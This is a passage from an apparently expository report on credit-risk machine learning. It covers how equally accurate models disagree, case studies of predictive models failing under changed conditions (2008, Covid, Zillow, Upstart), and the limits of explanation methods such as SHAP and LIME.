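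Such models can give conflicting predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, measured it on nine public datasets of 1,000 to 251,503 records each. He describes them all as credit risk data, though one records whether bank customers opened a savings deposit. For each dataset he trained up to 20 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and logistic regressions, and kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome, such as a borrower who defaulted, higher than one without it.

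When the models' average confidence was above 90%, they almost always agreed with the best model. Near the decision threshold, 50% to 80% of them contradicted it. Average disagreement was 6.2% for people with the more common outcome and 13.8% for those with the rarer one, which in most credit data is default. Cavus also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. This reduced disagreement overall but increased it in two small datasets where the models were already well calibrated.

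The study probably overstates how often equally good models disagree. In the largest dataset the best AUC was 0.856, so the 5% tolerance would admit a model with an AUC of 0.813, which many lenders would consider clearly worse. The study also treated a probability above 50% as a prediction of default, but lenders would normally reject an applicant at a much lower probability. Still, randomness alone can cause a lot of disagreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied random elements of training, such as data order, and found that sometimes the predictions for up to about half of the test cases depended on which of several similarly accurate models was used. A larger Rashomon set did not always mean more disagreement.

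For a supervisor concerned about a crisis, the main limitation of this work is that it measures disagreement in ordinary conditions. On the lender's test data, models A and B would hardly disagree. Agreement in unfamiliar conditions is also weak evidence that the models are right, because models can agree and still all be wrong (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*). *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the good models someone happens to find may not be typical of all the good models. In a healthcare case study, it also warns that biased data can lead every good model to rate the same qualified people as risky. Similarly, data from calm years could lead every model a lender tries to underestimate the risk of a recession.

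### How far theory, constraints and longer histories can help

Past accuracy is still informative when conditions change only slightly. Hsu and colleagues show that good models remain close to the best under small distribution shifts. Suppose one loan in 100 comes from new conditions and the rest are like the old ones. If each model's error on a loan is between 0 and 1, its average error can change by at most 0.01. A model that was within 0.01 of the best one before the change must therefore be within 0.03 of the best one after it. In a national recession, however, nearly all the loans are in new conditions, so this calculation gives almost no guarantee.

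A lender can also narrow the set with knowledge from outside its data. In the epidemic example, a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would settle *D*, and β would follow from the growth rate. Using such knowledge does not have to make a model less accurate in ordinary conditions. D'Amour and colleagues found in a preliminary test that a kidney model with no information about the time of day did just as well on ordinary data, although it could still rely on which blood tests doctors had ordered.

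The lender could require that predicted defaults never fall as unemployment rises. This would exclude a neural network whose predictions fall, but models A and B both meet the requirement. Requiring predicted defaults always to rise with unemployment would exclude B, but it would not determine how steeply they should rise.

Longer histories can make a bigger difference. Suppose the lender obtains records from an old recession with 8% unemployment, in which 10.9% of loans defaulted, exactly as model A predicts. If model B were retrained on these records, its predicted default rate would level off at 8% unemployment instead of 5.5%. At 10% unemployment it would predict losses of about £55 million, and the gap between the models would shrink from £64 million to £37 million. But this assumes that borrowers today would react as borrowers did then. If lending standards, interest rates or government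 support have changed, the old records may narrow the set of plausible models to ones that predict today's losses wrongly. Records from one recession also cannot separate the effects of unemployment, falling house prices and scarce credit if all three happened at once.

Researchers have also developed ways to make good models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents a method that finds cases where two models disagree, checks which model is further from the known outcomes, and corrects that model. This greatly reduced disagreement in the paper's experiments. The method would not help with models A and B, because they disagree only where the lender has no outcomes to check.

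A model based on a good theory can extrapolate successfully. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a method that searches for short formulas used the same rows as TabPFN and got 76.1% of the answers beyond the training range right on school-level problems, because a short formula had produced most of those numbers. On competition-level problems, it got only 15.7% right. According to Rocha and colleagues, for a neural network to extrapolate correctly, it must be able to represent the true relation exactly, and the training data must be sufficient to identify that relation. For a network made of straight pieces, the data must include every bend in the relation. If defaults start to accelerate at 8% unemployment, when many firms run out of savings, no method could learn this from data that stop at 5.5%.

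*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on economic theory. It compares two theories of risk-taking with two flexible machine learning methods in predicting how much money people would accept in place of a gamble. When trained and tested on the same group of people, machine learning was slightly better for most groups. The study then trained the methods on some groups and tested them on others, expressing each error as a multiple of the lowest error any of the methods could achieve in the new group. Prospect theory, which allows for people misjudging probabilities, was much less likely to make very large errors than a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The middle 90% of results ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

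That advantage almost disappeared when all the groups faced the same gambles. Theory helped when the inputs changed, but it helped little when people in different groups responded differently to the same inputs. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that economic models had a similar advantage in recommending cash-transfer policies for new places, but says more evidence is needed on how widely the result holds. Choosing between gambles is also much simpler than running a business through a recession. If the finding carries over to lending, a sound theory of default would help a lender predict what happens when unemployment goes from 5% to 10%, but it would help little if borrowers in the next recession behave differently from those in the last.

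## How predictive models fared when conditions changed

Past accuracy is weak evidence of how a model will perform when conditions change, and this is as true of readable formulas as of opaque models. Statisticians could read many of the formulas that failed in the financial crisis of 2007–08, so the crisis is a useful control case for more recent failures of machine learning.

### Readable formulas in 2007–08

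Value-at-risk estimates a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is £10 million, its model implies a loss of more than £10 million on about one trading day in 100. Value-at-risk does not indicate how large the loss will be on that day. Banks usually calculate it from past price movements.

The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on US mortgage investments in 2007. The next year it acknowledged to shareholders that its value-at-risk figures relied on five years of data from a mostly favourable period and on the top credit ratings of its mortgage securities. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that markets had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price changes followed a bell curve, even one such day would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so a wrong model is a much more likely explanation.

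Models of mortgage default failed too, including a supervisor's own. The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, ran a stress test with a published default formula. In 2015 the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator had never updated the formula's weights while the test was in force, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Both errors made the predicted losses much too low. The government took control of the two companies in September 2008.

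Bad incentives also changed the relationship between a model's inputs and the risk of default. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors. The investors saw a borrower's credit score but not, for example, a loan officer's doubts about the borrower's job. Lenders therefore had less reason to act on such doubts, and borrowers with a given score became riskier. A default model fitted to the early years underestimated later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

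Opacity played some part in the crisis, because many mortgage securities were so complicated that investors could not easily tell what they owned. But the default formulas were readable, and knowing exactly how they worked did not make their predictions right. Because the regulator's formula was published and readable, any outsider with recent loan data could have refitted it and compared the results.

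### British banks during Covid-19

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine learning. The 26 banks that answered held about 88% of UK bank assets. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had harmed their models' performance. The article attributes this to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause their payments. It adds that traditional models also needed recalibrating.

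Payment holidays show how an accurate explanation can mislead. Suppose the hypothetical bank's model lowers a borrower's predicted probability of default by 0.5 percentage points because she has missed no payments. Before the pandemic, that record meant she had kept up with her mortgage. In 2020 it could also mean that she had lost her job and the bank had agreed to a payment holiday, which British credit files generally did not record as a missed payment. The feature attribution would be the same in both cases and would correctly describe the model's calculation. Lenders could not have foreseen this in 2019, but by the spring of 2020 they knew about the payment holidays and could have worked out which inputs would be distorted.

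Government support also weakened the usual link between unemployment and default. When US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, model A, the logistic regression that extends its straight line, would have predicted that about half of the small-business loans in the earlier example would default. Model B, the tree ensemble with flat predictions, would still have predicted 5.5%. US consumer lending saw nothing close to the default rate that model A implies. At Upstart, an American online lending platform, defaults in 2020 were about 50% below expectations. Model B would probably have been closer to the truth, but only because it could not respond to high unemployment.

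The survey gives little idea of how serious the harm was. It covered every use of machine learning, including customer service and fraud detection. The Bank's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021), cautions that the answers do not show the effect on banks' finances. The Bank concluded that firms needed to monitor and validate models more continuously. That would help a bank notice a change sooner, but a model that predicts loan defaults may need months of repayments before its errors become visible.

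### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to help buy homes, which it then renovated and resold. To make money, it had to predict what each home would sell for several months later. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. The division that included the programme lost $422 million before tax that quarter, and Zillow expected a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth.

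Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the error was perhaps 8% of a typical price. An error of that size is not enormous for a house-price forecast, but it was ruinous for a business with thin margins. It happened while US house prices were still rising.

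Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Investors who sued the company put more of the blame on human decisions. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises their complaint, which says that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. To catch up, it launched "Project Ketchup", which added "overlays" to a pricing process that had relied on an algorithm and specialist analysts. If these overlays raised the offers, as the investors allege, Zillow overpaid partly because its managers wanted to buy more homes. The court has not decided whether this is true. In July 2026 a judge set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

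Sellers' choices may have added to the losses. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and an algorithm values one at $420,000 and the other at $380,000. The valuations are right on average, but if the company offers those prices, only the first owner is likely to accept, and the company overpays by $20,000. Foreseeing this problem did not require looking inside the algorithm.

An explanation of the algorithm might have given a partial warning. If it had shown that the forecasts relied heavily on recent price growth, a reviewer could have asked what would happen when growth slowed. But it would not have covered the overlays or the sellers' choices. There was a simpler warning in Zillow's own figures, which showed that it was buying more than three homes for each one it sold, so most of its recent predictions had not yet been tested by a sale.

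### Upstart's loans in 2021 and 2022

Upstart uses machine learning to estimate the risk of personal loans. Banks and investors fund most of these loans. During the pandemic, US government payments helped many borrowers keep up with their debts. The payments ended in 2021, inflation rose, and from March 2022 the central bank raised interest rates quickly. In August 2022 Upstart (2022) published the annual return it had targeted for each quarter's loans and the return it now expected.

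| Loans made in | Target return | Expected return as of July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2018 | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| Q2 2020 | 9.3% | 13.5% |
| Q4 2020 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| Q2 2021 | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Q4 2021 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Q1 2022 | 7.4% | 5.2% |

Upstart pointed out that loans from 12 of its 17 quarters had beaten their return targets, and that an investor who put the same amount into each quarter could expect 9.8% a year. However, it had arranged far more lending in 2021 than in 2020, so the average dollar did worse. The company also said it had expected defaults to rise when the government payments ended. If so, its return targets for late 2021 allowed for far too little of the rise.

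The model still ranked borrowers well. Among loans made from 2018 to 2021, annual default rates ranged from 0.7% in Upstart's safest grade to 11.5% in its riskiest. But a model can rank borrowers perfectly and still get the overall level of defaults wrong. If it predicts default rates of 1%, 3% and 6% for three groups and the actual rates are 2%, 6% and 12%, the order is right but the lender has twice the defaults it planned for. The AUC measures only ranking, so it would not reveal this error.

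Upstart's chief executive made much the same distinction in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), writing that it was not realistic to expect the model to predict major economic events or policy changes reliably. He said the aim was to react quickly and deliver the target return on average over a full economic cycle. For an investor in 2021, that statement would have been more useful than any explanation of a single loan. A feature attribution might have shown, correctly, that an applicant's recent payment record lowered her estimated risk, but not that government money had helped her make those payments.

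Some warning signs were public. The government payments had end dates, and S&P Global (2022) reported that by March 2022 an analyst had downgraded Upstart's shares because borrowers were falling behind on recent loans. Even so, outsiders also underestimated the losses. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS (2024) initially expected losses of 14.65% on one pool of Upstart loans securitised in 2022, and later raised its forecast to 33.75%. Another rating agency, KBRA (2026), reported that a 2021 pool had repaid all its notes in full, but such notes have a cushion that absorbs some losses first, so their repayment does not show that the default predictions were right.

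The main cause seems to have been a change in the economy that made borrowers with similar records riskier. Incentives may have contributed, since Upstart earned most of its revenue from fees while others usually bore the losses. The company denied taking more risk to grow. Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to check either account.

### An overreaction in 2025

Upstart's chief executive told investors that the company had improved its model's ability to detect and respond to economic conditions during 2022 (Upstart, 2023). In the third quarter of 2025, the company's index of economic risk rose by almost 0.2 points, and the model responded by approving fewer applicants and charging higher rates. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records that the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, even though applications were at their highest in more than three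 years. Loans totalled $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*.

The index soon fell again. Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting" but had behaved as designed. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error. For example, if a lender checks 10,000 borrowers each month and 1% of them usually miss a payment, the measured rate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points by chance alone, which can look like a 10% rise in risk. Averaging four months of data would halve the error, but the lender would take longer to recognise a real downturn. Upstart said it had found ways to cut this unwanted volatility by about half.

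Upstart's executives could explain what the model had done, and the company published its risk index every month, but they still set a revenue forecast that they then had to cut. They needed to know beforehand how far approvals would fall if the index rose by 0.2 points. Even afterwards, they could not be sure that the model had been wrong, because a lender never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Gu said that with hindsight it could be called "a bit of a false negative", but Girouard would not go that far.

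Human judgement is hard to separate from the model's behaviour here. Girouard said that Upstart does not overrule its model, but Gu said the company had knowingly chosen to make it more conservative. Investors have sued over alleged errors in both directions. A 2022 complaint, summarised by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, alleged that the model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates. In April 2026 another investor alleged that a new version, Model 22, overreacted to such factors. Kevin LaCroix, who blogs about such lawsuits at The D&O Diary, expressed surprise in *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) that a lender had got into trouble for being too cautious.

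### Comparing simple and complex models

These cases came to public attention largely because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often machine learning models fail. Lenders whose models coped well with 2022 had less to explain to investors. The Bank of England's survey did not select banks for failure, but it relied on the banks' own judgement of their models. The public accounts of Zillow and Upstart also do not include a simple, readable model that predicted the same outcomes at the same time, so it is unclear whether one would have lost less.

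In 2019 Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues studied loans from a Chinese fintech firm around a regulatory change in late 2017 that reduced the supply of credit. After the change, a model that combined machine learning with unconventional data, such as information from phone apps, predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models. Its advantage was smaller for borrowers with longer credit histories. Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy found that a deep learning model consistently outperformed a conventional credit score on US data that included the 2007–09 crisis, although both used the same kind of credit records.

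These results count against the idea that complex models necessarily do worse in a crisis. They are less informative about the size of a bank's losses. A credit score ranks borrowers by risk but does not by itself predict how many will default, so a model can rank them better than the score does and still get the total number of defaults badly wrong. The Chinese study covers one credit squeeze at one firm, and its machine learning model benefited from extra data as well as a more flexible method.

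In Upstart's own figures, default rates differed about 16-fold between its best and worst risk grades, but only about threefold between the highest and lowest bands of FICO score, the standard American credit score. This comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because it covers only people who received loans through Upstart. Applicants with low FICO scores were more likely to get these loans if the model's other data suggested they would repay, which would make low scores look less risky than they are among applicants in general. A fairer test would compare both methods on applicants whom neither had selected, and would check the predicted number of defaults as well as the ranking.

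## What explanation methods can and cannot show

In several of these cases, an accurate explanation of a prediction would have given little warning that the prediction was about to go wrong, partly because of how explanation methods work. Firms mostly apply post-hoc methods to opaque models, in which a separate procedure produces the explanation after training. The procedure typically runs the model on a selection of inputs and summarises the outputs, so what an explanation can reveal depends on the choice of inputs and the form of the summary.

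### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method of feature attribution. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it was among the explanation methods British financial firms used most in 2024. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Each partner's share is the average amount by which their joining raises the proceeds, taken over every order in which the partners could join one at a time. In SHAP, the model's inputs are the partners and its prediction is the proceeds.

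Suppose a model predicts a borrower's chance of default from two inputs, debt and local unemployment. It predicts 3% on average for the bank's borrowers and 10% for one of them. To estimate what the model would predict from her debt alone, SHAP keeps her debt fixed, fills in local unemployment from other borrowers' records, and averages the outputs. This gives 5%. Keeping only her local unemployment fixed gives 4%.

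| Order of joining | Debt adds | Unemployment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then unemployment | 2 points (3% to 5%) | 5 points (5% to 10%) |
| Unemployment, then debt | 6 points (4% to 10%) | 1 point (3% to 4%) |
| Average | 4 points | 3 points |

The two shares add up to 7 percentage points, the gap between the borrower's 10% and the average of 3%. Researchers call this property completeness, or efficiency.

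For a model with *d* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the inputs in the set *S* are fixed at the borrower's values, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out input *i*. The factorials weight each set by the proportion of joining orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

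*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that Shapley's rule is the only one with these four properties: the shares add up to the gap, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares. These properties are attractive, but they don't make the shares easy to interpret. In the example, debt alone adds 2 points and unemployment alone adds 1, so the other 4 points come from the combination. SHAP splits those 4 points equally, which brings unemployment's share to 3 points. If unemployment in the borrower's town returned to normal, the prediction would fall from 10% to about 5%, not to the 7% a reviewer might expect from that share. Such combinations are especially important in a recession, when several inputs worsen together.

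SHAP can give an input a share of zero even when the model uses it. Suppose the borrower's unemployment lowers the average prediction by 1 point when it is added before debt and raises it by 1 point when it is added after. SHAP averages the two effects to zero, although unemployment raises the prediction by 1 point for someone with her debts. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs more extreme examples, in which SHAP gives zero to the only input relevant to the prediction.

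The shares also depend on how SHAP fills in the missing inputs. Suppose a model uses unemployment and ignores business closures, but the two have always moved together. It predicts 6% for a borrower, against an average of 3%. If the software fills in missing inputs from randomly chosen borrowers, unemployment gets all 3 percentage points of the difference. If it uses only borrowers who match her on the inputs already fixed, fixing closures also fixes unemployment, so each input gets 1.5 points. Random filling describes the model's calculation more accurately, but it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as high unemployment with few closures. Matching avoids such combinations but credits an input that the model ignores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ only in this choice. Validators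 need to know which version a bank used for the SHAP values it reports.

### Nearby approximations, smallest changes and average effects

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a model near one case, such as a single borrower. It makes copies of the borrower's record with small changes, such as more debt or less unemployment, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the borrower. The weights in this formula are the explanation. They describe how the prediction responds to small changes and may be badly wrong for large ones.

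A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would change the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received one with £45,000. Software finds such a change by testing altered versions of the application until the decision changes. A counterfactual is often more useful to a customer than a list of each input's share of the result, because it suggests something to do. But many small changes may each reverse the decision, and the search can return one that is no use to the applicant, such as being ten years older.

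Other methods plot how predictions change with one input across many borrowers. For a partial dependence plot, the software sets unemployment to 4% for every borrower, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 4.5%, 5% and so on. The average can hide opposite effects. If higher house prices lower the predictions for homeowners and raise them equally for renters, the plotted line may be flat. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each borrower, which would show predictions falling for homeowners and rising for renters.

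Like SHAP with random filling, both kinds of plot may run the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. An accumulated local effects plot largely avoids this by dividing unemployment into narrow bands and using only the borrowers in each band. The software changes their unemployment value from the bottom of the band to the top and averages the changes in prediction. It then adds up these averages from one band to the next. Since each step uses only borrowers who are already close to that level of unemployment, the curve cannot extend beyond the range of the data.

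### Two models with the same explanation

The earlier example of two small-business loan models shows why this is a problem for judging behaviour under stress. The lender's data cover unemployment of 3.5% to 5.5%. Within that range the models make almost the same predictions, but above 5.5% model A's predictions keep rising while model B's stay flat.

Suppose an analyst uses SHAP to explain a prediction for a firm in a town with 5.5% unemployment, and fills in missing values from firms in towns with 4.5% unemployment. Both models predict 5.5% for the firm and 4.1% for the others, so unemployment's share is 1.4 points in each model. With a different mix of firms, the shares would change but still match. SHAP uses only the models' outputs at combinations of this firm's values and the other firms' values. If all these combinations lie inside the calm range, the two models' outputs differ by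 less than 0.1 points. Each share is an average of differences between two outputs of the same model, so the two models' shares cannot differ by more than 0.2 points, and they would be identical if the outputs were.

Any method that uses only outputs from inside the calm range, whether or not it uses Shapley's formula, will give practically the same explanation for both models, unless it magnifies the tiny steps in model B. The explanations may be perfectly accurate about both models, but they contain no information about the £64 million difference between the models' loss estimates at 10% unemployment.

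Some explanation methods do test a model outside the range of the data. If LIME makes copies of the firm with unemployment spread evenly from 5% to 6%, half of the copies fall where model B's predictions are flat. The fitted formula would raise the predicted default rate by about 1.6 points per point of unemployment for model A, but only by about 0.7 for model B. A counterfactual search for the unemployment rate at which predicted defaults reach 10% would return 7.7% for model A and find no such rate for model B. A partial dependence plot would also show the difference between the models if the analyst extended it to 10% unemployment, though software usually draws such plots only over the range of the data.

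In each case, the useful information comes from running the model on unfamiliar inputs. At 10% unemployment, SHAP would attribute about 14 percentage points of model A's prediction and 1.4 of model B's to unemployment, but the predictions, 18.2% and 5.5%, already show the difference.

### An impossibility theorem

Attributions can also mislead about the effects of small changes well inside the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who must infer from an attribution alone how the model responds to an input near a particular case. For example, a reviewer might want to know whether slightly higher unemployment would raise or lower the predicted default rate. She could use any rule to decide, such as taking a positive share to mean that the prediction rises with unemployment.

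The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input gets the share it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, which is mostly used for neural networks, adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

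There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, some of the background cases used to calculate the average must lie outside the neighbourhood the reviewer is asking about. Second, for each behaviour she is trying to tell apart, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way inside the neighbourhood and follow a couple of joined straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition.

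Suppose the reviewer starts from the hypothesis that the prediction rises, and the alternative is that it falls. Her rule's specificity is the probability that she keeps the hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the prediction actually falls. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

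A rule guaranteed to detect falling predictions at least 80% of the time may therefore detect rising ones only 20% of the time. The reviewer could do as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "falls" at random 80% of the time.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the case but get the same attribution. Suppose half the background borrowers live in towns with 3% unemployment and half in towns with 5%. The borrower's own town has 5%, and the reviewer wants to know how the prediction changes between 4.5% and 5.5%. Two models, C and D, use only unemployment. Both predict a 2% default rate at 3% unemployment and a 4% default rate at 5%. Their average prediction over the background is 3%, so by completeness unemployment gets a share of 1 percentage point in both. Yet over the range the reviewer is asking about, C's prediction rises from 3.5% to 4.5%, while D's falls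 from 4.5% to 3.5%. Because the share is the same, no rule based on it can distinguish the two models.

Linearity extends this to models with many inputs. If a model has 20 inputs but only unemployment affects its output, unemployment must get the same share as in a model with no other inputs. More generally, changing a model's outputs for inputs away from the borrower's can give unemployment any share without changing how the model behaves near her.

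To test whether the same problem arises in real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks to similar accuracy with different random seeds and picked 20 test cases. They measured each network's true behaviour by changing one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Then they used attributions to guess whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Guesses based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost all the experiments.

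LIME and methods that use the network's slope at the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that a particular bank's SHAP values are misleading. It also does not cover simple models such as linear ones, whose behaviour SHAP recovers correctly. Nor does it cover every method, because the model's slope at the case, if it has one there, is always a reliable guide to sufficiently small changes. However, SHAP can still fail when the class of models is restricted. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a family of simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution is wrong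 between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions.

Tree ensembles, which are common in credit scoring, do not strictly meet the assumption about straight pieces, because their predictions change in steps. This probably offers little protection, since models C and D could be built from steps instead of slopes and their shares would still match.

The theorem also applies less to recessions than its name might suggest. If a supervisor asks what happens anywhere between 0% and 10% unemployment, every background borrower may lie inside that range, in which case the theorem's assumption about the background fails. The example of models A and B covers this case with a simpler argument. Together, the theorem and the example show that SHAP values alone reveal little about how a model responds to changes in unemployment, small or large.

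### When a simplified explanation meets different borrowers

A different theorem treats an explanation as a simplified model in its own right. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, considers the predictions someone would make by following the explanation, and compares them with those of the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. On the training data, the two have almost the same average error, within a small amount ε₀. But there is a group of cases for which the explanation is systematically wrong, with an average error at least δ higher than that of the true relationship. If conditions then change so that a fraction λ of cases comes from this group and the rest are distributed as before, the explanation's excess error is at least

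λδ − ε₀

For example, suppose 2% of a bank's borrowers are self-employed. An explanation that leaves out self-employment has an average error 0.4 higher for them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is right about everyone else. Its excess error over all borrowers is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, so it passes a test with an ε₀ of 0.01. Now suppose a quarter of the bank's cases come from this group and the rest have the old mix. By the theorem, the excess error is at least 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.09. The actual figure is about 0.106, because the old mix also contains some self-employed borrowers.

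Beyond this weighted average, the proof relies mainly on the assumption that a badly explained group exists. An explanation simpler than the true relationship must differ from it somewhere, but the differences could be too small to matter, or could affect cases that never become common. Li concludes that a modest shift can reveal the errors in any single explanation. That follows only if δ is large enough, because the proof guarantees no excess error when λδ is no greater than ε₀.

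Li also describes the true relationship as robust to the shift, but the theorem shows only that its average error changes by at most λ*B*, where *B* is the largest possible error. In the example, this bound allows a change of 0.25, which is larger than the explanation's excess error.

For supervisors, the theorem's most important limit is that the badly explained group is already in the training data. The theorem therefore covers a recession that makes a familiar kind of borrower more common, but not one that creates conditions the bank has never recorded. It also measures an explanation against the truth, whereas a validator usually asks first how faithful the explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. The same arithmetic works if the bank's model replaces the true relationship. The result then supports checking a simplified explanation separately for small groups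 that a downturn could enlarge, as a precaution.

### Explanations that change when the bank retrains

Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs and trained five kinds of model on them. All five had low error, and their SHAP values agreed on the two most important inputs. But two of the models reversed the order of the other two inputs, missed payments and the share of available credit in use, whose true importance was almost equal.

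Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested how often correlated inputs change order in an importance ranking when only the random seed changes. They trained 20 gradient-boosting models on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the inputs by their average SHAP values. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than a tenth of the models. The same was true of 93% of the datasets with 20 or more inputs.

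They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 similar models the lender had used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which probably matters little to a supervisor. A swap between unemployment and business closures would matter much more, because one could rise without the other in the next recession.

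This instability does not always occur in lending data. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of inputs in 32,581 loans from the American lender Lending Club, even though some inputs were strongly correlated. Rankings flip when two inputs are correlated and about equally important, but in this dataset one input in each correlated pair was clearly more important than the other.

Most of the instability comes from the models rather than from SHAP's own sampling. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on a medical dataset and found that 87% of pairs of inputs changed order in more than a tenth of the networks. When they kept one network and recalculated its SHAP values 20 times with different background samples, only 11% of pairs changed order that often, or 4% with larger samples. Because the changes mainly reflect differences between the networks, they are a useful sign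 that the data do not determine which inputs a model should rely on.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models rank some inputs differently, no ranking of inputs by importance can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of many models and reporting inputs as tied when the average cannot separate them. On a German credit dataset, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which one pair of inputs changed order from 40% to zero. The average gives a steadier picture of what the data support, but it may not describe any of the 25 models, and a bank that uses one of them still needs to know how that one works.

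Lin and Wang (2025) wrote in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* that the stability of SHAP values across model runs had received little attention despite the method's popularity in credit risk. A validator can check stability by retraining the model several times and comparing the explanations, if the bank or its supplier can retrain it.

### Methods that disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In tests on images, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a rank correlation of about 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but only 0.001 between Integrated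 Gradients and another gradient-based method.

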